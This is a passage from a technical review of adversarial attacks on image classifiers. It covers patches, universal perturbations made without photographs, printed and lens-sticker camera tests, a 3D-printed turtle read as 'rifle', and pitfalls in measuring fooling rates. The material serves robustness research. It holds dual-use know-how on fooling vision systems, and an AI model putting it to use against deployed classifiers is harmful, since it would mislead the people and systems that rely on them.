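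"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) optimised patches to make five ImageNet networks output the label "toaster", and tested each patch size on 400 photographs, placing the patch at random. A picture of a real toaster was far less effective than a patch of the same size. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% confidence after a patch printed as a sticker was placed beside the banana. On a phone app not used in the optimisation, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

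*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) notes that Brown's patches have to cover about 10% of the image to succeed around 90% of the time. Its own patches cover only 2% and sit in a corner away from the main object. Each optimisation step raises the target label's logit on Inception v3 and lowers the logit of whichever label is currently highest.

A patch optimised on a single photograph made the network give that photograph the target label in 91% of cases. But moving the patch by even one pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed on other photographs unless a border of the original photograph, about 25% on each side, was moved with it. The patch evidently depended on its immediate surroundings.

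They then made patches using 100 photographs and random positions. On 100 new photographs, these patches produced the target label 89% of the time and removed the original label every time. The network and patch size were unchanged, so the improvement came from varying the background and position. A single photograph is therefore a poor background for making a patch that works on other photographs, and a single blank image could easily be as bad.

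Researchers disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues think a patch is more salient to the network than any real object, because training on one label per picture teaches a network to find the most prominent item. Karmon and colleagues tested this by using gradients to restore the correct label. In some cases, nearly all the changes were outside the patch, which they take as evidence that the network doesn't treat the patch as the source of the error. But gradients show which pixels would most easily change the answer, which need not be the pixels that caused it.

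### Patches made on black and noise backgrounds

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *A data independent approach to generate adversarial patches*, made patches without any photographs. To make an untargeted patch, they pasted it onto a black image at random positions and optimised it to maximise activations throughout the network, using the same kind of loss as GD-UAP. They tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks had labelled correctly. With patches covering 10% of the image, those made for a single network fooled that network on more than 90% of photographs, and those tested on an unseen network fooled it on more than 70%. They don't report how often a plain patch of the same size changes a label, so some of these errors may come from covering part of the object.

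The patches consist of many small circles, and one patch made VGG-16 label 97.1% of the photographs "bubble". Zhou and colleagues suggest that circles appear because they look the same after rotation.

Three backgrounds were compared for making targeted patches: plain black, random noise, and black with the earlier untargeted patch pasted on it. The patch made on the third background produced the label "toaster" on about 80% of photographs when it covered 10% of the image, and the other two did far worse. A patch made from photographs with Brown's method did better than all three on the network used to make it. On unseen networks, however, the photograph-free patch did slightly better, averaging 45.0% over eight other target labels, compared with 41.2% for Brown's method and 5.3% for pictures of the real objects.

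Zhou and colleagues think the untargeted patch helps because it contains vague information about the training data. A simpler explanation is that the targeted patch then has to raise the logit of its label above another high logit. On a black background, no other label competes strongly with "toaster", but a cluster of circles gives "bubble" a high logit, much as a photographed object raises the logit of its own label. Putting an unrelated texture with a strong label on the black background would help to distinguish the two explanations.

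Either way, the result resembles the sea lion experiment, where small universal perturbations made from white or noise images also failed to produce the chosen label on photographs. Even without a perturbation budget, the pattern has to be made on a background that competes with it.

### Printed photographs

ImageNet pictures are photographs of real objects, so tests on image files can show whether a pattern fools a classifier on real photographs. Camera tests show whether the pattern still works after a printer, the lighting and a lens have altered it.

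Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and perturbed pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone roughly straight, in ordinary indoor light, and didn't otherwise control the conditions. A program cropped the pictures from the pages and ran them through Inception v3. Each test used 102 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

The table shows the share of pictures the network labelled correctly. The last column covers only pictures that the perturbation had made the network mislabel, and shows how often the network labelled them correctly when they were viewed through a camera.

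| Attack and budget | Clean, photographed | Perturbed, file | Perturbed, photographed | Correct label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| One step, 8 | 70.6% | 30.4% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| Many steps, 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, 8 | 72.5% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Least likely label, 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely label, 8 | 76.5% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 86.3% |

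The last attack takes many steps towards the label that the network rates least likely. It almost always worked on the image files but lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed, while the crude one-step attack with a budget of 16 lost almost none. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because attacks with many steps rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. Each test used only about 100 pictures, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

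In a separate test on image files, changing the brightness or contrast rarely restored the correct label, but blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80% to 90% of pictures altered by the many-step attacks. JPEG compression also weakened GD-UAP's blank-start pattern, so a camera would probably weaken such a pattern too.

Kurakin and colleagues computed each perturbation from the same photograph they added it to before printing. Some perturbations still fooled the classifier when the prints were photographed, but the experiment didn't test whether a perturbation made from one image works on another.

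### A sticker on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, instead put the pattern on the camera, by sticking transparent film printed with small dots over the lens. The same pattern affected everything the camera recorded, so the sticker is a physical version of a universal perturbation. It is a very limited one, though, because it can't produce the fine detail of most digital perturbations. A dot on a lens is far out of focus and appears as a faint, blurry spot.

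They model each dot as a blend:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × dot colour

Here α is the dot's opacity, which is highest at the centre and fades towards the edge. To find realistic values, they photographed scenes with and without 50 printed dots and fitted the model to the pairs. They then fixed the size and opacity and optimised only the positions and colours, choosing from ten printable colours.

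Each sticker's dots were optimised on ImageNet photographs of a single class. The keyboard sticker, for example, was optimised on 1,000 photographs of keyboards to make ResNet-50 label them "mouse". In a simulation on ImageNet test files, six dots cut the share of keyboards labelled correctly from 85% to 48%, and 36% were labelled "mouse".

For the camera test, they filmed real objects through the printed stickers from various angles and distances, and classified 1,000 frames per video.

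| Object and target label | Correct | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, "mouse" | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard, "space bar" | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign, "guitar pick" | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
| Street sign, "envelope" | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug, "candle" | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

On average, the network gave the target label to 52.5% of frames. That is higher than in the simulation, but the comparison is weak because the simulation covers many different keyboards and each video shows a single object. Li and colleagues don't report results for the same objects through a clean lens, so changes in angle may account for some of the errors, though they are unlikely to produce the target label in half the frames.

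### Camera tests without photographs

Nobody seems to have published a camera test of a small perturbation made from a blank or noise image, even in 2025 or 2026. The existing camera tests of patterns made without photographs all involve larger changes.

The closest test is by Zhou and colleagues, who printed a "toaster" patch that they had made without photographs and placed it in several real scenes. They photographed the scenes with a phone from different distances and angles. Inception v3, which they had also used to make the patch, labelled the scenes correctly without the patch and labelled all the examples they show "toaster" with it. They give no success rate or number of attempts, so the test shows only that such a patch can work through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues mention an informal experiment by Dileep George in which whole fooling images still fooled networks when photographed.

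In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) report better numbers for a related case. They optimised the surface colours of computer models of objects, such as a turtle, so that Inception v3 would give a chosen label from any viewpoint. Each step averaged over computer-generated views with random positions, lighting and plain background colours, and a penalty kept the surface colours close to the originals. They also simulated camera noise and printing errors before 3D-printing two of the objects in colour.

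In 100 photographs of the turtle from different viewpoints, the network labelled it "rifle" in 82 and "turtle" in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Plain backgrounds evidently didn't stop these patterns from working in real scenes. But the turtle was present throughout the optimisation, so its pattern was optimised to change the label of an object, unlike a pattern made on a blank image. Athalye and colleagues also photographed the same turtle they had modelled, so the test doesn't show whether its pattern would change the label of anything else.

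## How success is measured

The main score in the camera test of the 3D-printed turtle was how often the network classified it as a rifle. Most studies of perturbations instead count any change of label, and some count every wrong label. A perturbation can score very differently on these measures, and which of two perturbations scores higher can depend on the measure used.

### One perturbation, five scores

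Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly. A perturbation changes 600 of the labels, 450 that were right and 150 that were wrong, and 30 of those 150 become right. The classifier now labels 700 − 450 + 30 = 280 photographs correctly. Of the 600 new labels, 120 are "sea lion", which the attacker chose in advance.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
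| Accuracy (70% before) | 280 / 1,000 | 28% |
| Error rate (30% before) | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Success on photographs first labelled correctly | 450 / 700 | 64% |
| Targeted fooling rate | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |

The fooling rate counts the 30 corrections as successes, which is odd for a measure of damage. But it only compares the classifier's outputs with and without the perturbation, so a tester doesn't need to know the correct labels. The error rate makes the perturbation look strongest, partly because the classifier was already wrong on 30% of the photographs.

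Suppose a second perturbation changes 500 labels, all of which were correct, and 400 of them become "sea lion". Its fooling rate is 50%, lower than the first perturbation's, but it cuts accuracy to 20% instead of 28%, and its targeted fooling rate is 40% instead of 12%.

Weng and colleagues leave out photographs that really show the target when they compute the targeted rate. This makes little difference on ImageNet, where the target is only one of 1,000 labels. With ten equally common classes, a perturbation that did nothing could score about 10% if those photographs were included. Their formula still counts photographs that the network mistook for the target before the perturbation was added.

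Targeted and untargeted scores can differ widely on a new network. Weng and colleagues used VGG-19 and ImageNet photographs to make perturbations for eight target labels. On VGG-19 itself, these produced the target label for 79.4% of photographs on average. On three other networks, they produced it for 0.8% but changed the label of 39.5%. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 produced the target label for 11.8% of photographs on other networks and changed the label of 47.7%, so targeted scores on new networks aren't always near zero.

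None of these scores measures how close a label came to changing. Liu and colleagues also measured this, on photographs the network had labelled correctly. They subtracted the correct label's logit from the highest other logit, so this margin is negative while the network is right and positive once it is wrong. A perturbation that moves the margin from −5 to −0.1 has nearly succeeded, though its fooling rate is still zero. An average margin can also mislead, since two photographs with margins of −1 and +9 average +4 even though only one of them has the wrong label.

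### Generalised fooling rate

Some networks don't give a picture a single label. To compare attacks on them, Mopuri and colleagues defined a generalised fooling rate in the GD-UAP paper:

GFR = (R − M(f(x + δ), f(x))) / R

Here M is any score for how well two outputs agree, and R is its highest possible value. For a classifier, M is the share of photographs whose label stays the same and R is 1, so the example above gives (1 − 0.4) / 1 = 60%.

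In semantic segmentation, M compares the regions the network marks with and without the perturbation. It is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, averaged over 21 categories. The table shows the generalised fooling rates for four segmentation networks.

| Network | Random values | Blank | Gaussian noise | All training photographs | Photographs with less background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
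| FCN-Alex | 14.3% | 80.2% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 9.2% | 49.4% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| DL-VGG | 10.7% | 55.9% | 59.0% | 44.8% | 66.7% |
| DL-RN101 | 8.8% | 37.1% | 35.6% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Blank-start patterns clearly work on this task too, and on DL-VGG they even beat patterns made from the full set of training photographs. The measure helps explain this, because about 65% of the pixels in those photographs are background. Much of the optimisation is therefore directed at background, which is only one of the 21 categories in the average. When Mopuri and colleagues kept only photographs that were less than half background, the rate rose from 44.8% to 66.7%. Three of the four rows contain a drop, although Mopuri and colleagues write that performance rises monotonically as the optimisation gets more information about the data.

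A network's output can change without becoming much less accurate. Random noise gave a generalised fooling rate of 14.3% on FCN-Alex, but the network's score against the true regions barely fell. Presumably, many of the changes replaced one mistake with another.

The formula also needs a score with a fixed maximum. In depth estimation, the share of pixels with a nearly correct distance is such a score. Using it in the formula gives 47.6% for the noise-start pattern and 24.3% for the photograph-start pattern on the ResNet-50-based network. The photograph-start pattern did more damage when measured by squared error, but squared error has no maximum, so the formula can't be applied to it. Mopuri and colleagues explain that this pattern changes the estimated distance of fewer pixels but by much more, often making the network miss nearby objects.

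### Random noise on VGG-16: 8.6% or 42.7%?

A fooling rate means little without the rate for random noise of the same size. For VGG-16, noise changed 8.6% of labels in the GD-UAP paper but 42.7% in Zhang and colleagues' paper on the cosine loss.

Both figures come from ImageNet's validation photographs, so the difference between them is most likely due to the noise. Mopuri and colleagues drew random values between −10 and +10, to match their perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs only as "a certain random noise", without giving its type or strength. It was probably much stronger than Mopuri's, because in another of Zhang's experiments, uniform noise with a budget of about 25 still left eight networks with an average accuracy of 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also write in the supplement that random noise has very limited influence on accuracy.

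Mopuri and colleagues needed the noise as a baseline, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted to see which labels photographs receive when noise causes many of those labels to change. Only the 8.6% figure is a suitable control for a budget of 10. GD-UAP's blank-start pattern changes 45.5% of VGG-16's labels, about five times that figure. Comparing it with 42.7% would wrongly suggest that the optimisation had achieved almost nothing.

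Even the 8.6% may be slightly too low for a fair comparison, because the random noise is weaker than an optimised pattern. Values drawn uniformly between −10 and +10 have a root-mean-square size of 5.8, while an optimised pattern with most of its entries at the limit has a size close to 10. A stricter control would move every colour value up or down by exactly 10, or shuffle the entries of the finished pattern. The result would probably still be low, since the random patterns that Co and colleagues tested also moved every value by the maximum and barely changed Inception v3's error rate.

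### Repeated runs, budgets and clipping

With 50,000 test photographs, the sampling error in a fooling rate is about 0.2 percentage points. Differences between runs of the same method are usually larger. Lee and colleagues ran PSP-UAP five times on each network, and its fooling rate had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on VGG-16 and 1.7 on ResNet-152. The standard deviation for TRM-UAP was 2.1 points on DenseNet-121.

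With the cosine loss, flat starting images did only 0.7 points better on average than uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues give no spread for these figures, and a gap this small could easily come from the random choices in each run. The 22-point gap between flat images and variable jigsaws is much too large to come from those choices.

Repeated runs can also show that an optimisation worked poorly. On MobileNet-v3, TRM-UAP fooled the network on 79.7% of photographs with a budget of 8 but only 73.1% with a budget of 10. Any pattern that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so the best pattern at 10 must do at least as well as the best at 8. The search at 10 must therefore have missed better patterns. A low fooling rate for a blank-start pattern could have the same cause, so it doesn't prove that no good pattern exists.

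A budget also needs a rule for clipping pixel values that fall outside the range an image file can store. If a pixel has a value of 250 and the pattern adds 10, an ordinary image file can store only 255, so the pixel rises by 5. A test that skips clipping therefore gives the attack an advantage on photographs with large white or black areas.

A test of a universal perturbation should also add the same δ to every photograph. Weng and colleagues compared a single pattern with a generator network that produces a different pattern for each photograph. They call the generator method universal too, because it needs no further training for new photographs. With one of their losses, the generator fooled VGG-16 on 99.6% of photographs. The single pattern, which is the only one of the two that meets the same-δ requirement, fooled it on 96.2%.

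### Networks other than the source

Testing on other networks can change how far apart two methods seem. Weng and colleagues reran several losses under the same set-up, with 20,000 photographs as starting images. On ResNet-50, the activation loss that GD-UAP uses reached 78.5% and the cosine loss 94.8%, a gap of 16 points. On four other networks, the same patterns averaged 35.1% and 71.3%, a gap of 36 points.

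The average success rate also depends on which other networks are tested. The activation-loss pattern made on VGG-19 changed the label for an average of 45.3% of photographs across four other networks. One of these was VGG-16, which has nearly the same design as VGG-19 and changed its label for 90.8% of photographs. The average for the remaining three was 30.1%. The usual five-network comparison includes both VGG networks, so a pattern made on one is always tested on the other, which it fools easily.

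### How photograph-free are the methods?

Photograph-free methods do not use photographs in the loss, but photographs often influence the result in other ways. Mopuri and Garg used held-out images to help decide when to stop Fast Feature Fool. GD-UAP tests the current pattern on 1,000 photographs from the VOC collection every 200 or 400 steps, and when the fooling rate stops improving, it returns the best recent pattern. TRM-UAP makes similar checks on a substitute collection.

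Mopuri and colleagues argue that an attacker could reasonably have 1,000 unrelated images. The VOC photographs come from a different source than ImageNet, but their content is related, since both include everyday objects such as dogs and buses.

Lee and colleagues chose PSP-UAP's settings on ImageNet training photographs. They also chose which layers to include for each network separately, by comparing results for different shares of the layers. They used 65% of the convolutional layers in ResNet-152 and 20% in Inception-v3.

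Using photographs to select a pattern does little to weaken the claim that patterns made without photographs transfer to them, because the photographs only help to choose among patterns that the optimisation has already produced. If a run lasts 10,000 steps and the program checks every 400, it chooses among 25 candidates. That choice adds less than five bits of information to a pattern with about 150,000 entries. If all 25 failed on photographs, choosing the best one wouldn't help. GD-UAP's final scores also avoid the bias of testing on the pictures used for selection, because they come from ImageNet's validation photographs rather than from VOC.

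Checking progress on 1,000 photographs weakens the practical argument for these methods, because an attacker who has those photographs could optimise on them directly. With the cosine loss and only 64 photographs, Zhang and colleagues reached a fooling rate of 96.0% on VGG-16, while GD-UAP's noise-start pattern reached 63.1%. The photograph-free method would then make sense mainly for attacking other networks.

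An attacker who truly has no photographs might also get lower fooling rates than the published ones, because they would have to guess when to stop and which layers to use. Choosing the layers is probably the larger problem, since it changes the optimisation objective. A run with a fixed length and the same settings for every network would show how much these choices affect the rates.

The jigsaw results come closest to that standard. Zhang and colleagues' published loop runs for a fixed number of rounds without checking the pattern on photographs, and it averaged 84.1% over the usual five networks. They may still have used test results when they designed the jigsaws, but knowing in general what works helps much less than checking the pattern during every run.

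### Image size and preprocessing

Most tests use pictures of the size the pattern was made for. VGG-16 usually takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but it can process other sizes. Zhang and colleagues tested a jigsaw-start pattern at five sizes, along with an "adaptive" version that they randomly resized during the optimisation.

| Picture width in pixels | Ordinary pattern | Adaptive pattern |
|---|---|---|
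| 112 | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| 168 | 54.1% | 64.3% |
| 224 | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| 280 | 64.8% | 70.0% |
| 336 | 62.9% | 71.5% |

Changing the input size lowers the ordinary pattern's score by between 25 and 35 points. The ordinary pattern scores higher than the adaptive one at 224 pixels, but the adaptive one scores higher at the other four sizes and on average over all five (70.8% against 66.0%). Zhang and colleagues describe the ordinary pattern as overfitted to one input size.

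The table has no row for random noise, so the results at the smallest size are hard to interpret. Small pictures contain less detail, so VGG-16 may label them with lower confidence, and its labels may change more easily. This could be why the ordinary pattern does slightly better at 112 pixels than at 168, even though 168 is closer to the pattern's original size.

The fooling rate also depends on how each picture is classified. A common way to gain a little accuracy is to classify ten crops of each picture and combine the answers. When Mopuri and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet, its accuracy on clean photographs rose from 69.7% to 70.9%. The fooling rates fell by 12 to 17 points, from 58.6% to 46.6% for the blank-start pattern, from 71.4% to 54.3% for the noise-start pattern and from 83.5% to 66.6% for the photograph-start pattern. The order of the starting images stayed the same.

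Preprocessing can also change which of two patterns fools a classifier more often. Weng and colleagues passed perturbed photographs through a purifier, a network that tries to remove perturbations before classification. The cosine-loss pattern's fooling rate on ResNet-50 fell from 94.8% to 23.2%, while the activation-loss pattern's fell only from 78.5% to 46.5%. A high fooling rate without preprocessing therefore doesn't guarantee a high rate with it. Both patterns were made from photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how a pattern made from a blank image would fare.

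### Figures that don't match

GD-UAP's noise-start pattern has a fooling rate of 63.1% on VGG-16 in its own paper, but Lee and colleagues list 90.0%, from a rerun by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues may have started GD-UAP from jigsaws as well as noise, as they did with TRM-UAP, and may have used a differently trained copy of VGG-16.

Weng and colleagues' independent rerun also gave higher figures than the original. With photographs as starting images, the activation loss reached 95.8% on VGG-16, compared with 77.8% in the GD-UAP paper, so the original settings probably weren't the best ones for this loss on VGG-16. On GoogLeNet, however, the original pattern started from noise did much better than the one in Liu and colleagues' rerun.

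Zhang and colleagues list another figure, 51.6%, for "GD-UAP+P" on VGG-16. It probably doesn't contradict the others, because the "P" most likely refers to the prior pattern that PD-UA adds, whose results appear next to this figure, rather than to GD-UAP's noise.

The 29.78% that Zhang and colleagues report for Fast Feature Fool on ResNet-152 is more suspicious. It matches GD-UAP's blank-start result to two decimal places, although the two methods use different losses and their results differ by 1.6 to 4.4 points on every other network. The five networks that Mopuri and Garg tested in the original Fast Feature Fool paper didn't include ResNet-152, and both Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues leave the entry empty.

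The most likely explanation is that someone copied GD-UAP's result into the wrong row. The 2018 paper on class impressions already contains the same number, so Zhang and colleagues probably didn't introduce the mistake, if it is one. Leaving out ResNet-152 only reduces the average advantage of class impressions over Fast Feature Fool on the source network from about 20 points to 18.

Other mistakes are easier to spot. Zhang and colleagues report averages for four earlier methods that are each 0.3 points too low, though the gaps they calculate from the averages are right. Liu and colleagues give 64.65% as the average of their GD-UAP rerun, but the five figures in that row average 70.9%. In the GD-UAP paper, strong JPEG compression lowers four networks' fooling rates by 14 to 30 points but appears to have no effect on the rates for the other two, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, probably because Mopuri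 and colleagues repeated the uncompressed figures by accident.

These errors don't change the broad results, but they are a reason to distrust small differences between methods, especially when one group copied its figures from another group's table.

### Can people see the perturbations?

Mopuri and Garg show a few sample pairs and call their perturbed pictures "perceptually indistinguishable" from the originals. A few pairs can't establish this for 50,000 photographs. The limit on perturbation size can't establish it either, because it caps the change to each colour value separately and doesn't account for how the changes are arranged.

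The arrangement matters because the same change can be easier to see in some parts of a photograph than in others. On a grey wall with a pixel value of 128, a striped pattern at the limit produces bands of 118 and 138. A viewer could well see those stripes on the wall but miss them on grass or fur. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that universal perturbations can leave visible artefacts on pictures with large plain regions, because the same pattern is added to every photograph. An attack made for one photograph can avoid this by putting its changes where there is already detail.

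A proper test of visibility would show viewers unlabeled clean and perturbed versions of many photographs and measure how often they pick the perturbed one. If they did no better than chance, the pattern would be invisible under those viewing conditions. The test would need to include both plain and detailed pictures, and it should fix the screen, the viewing distance and the time allowed, because a viewer who can zoom in or switch between versions will notice much more.

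Visibility also limits how far an attacker can raise the budget. In Lee and colleagues' sample pictures, the artefacts become more obvious as the budget grows from 8 to 16. With the same increase, a PSP-UAP pattern made on DenseNet-121 fools ResNet-50 on 77.9% of photographs, up from 37.6%.
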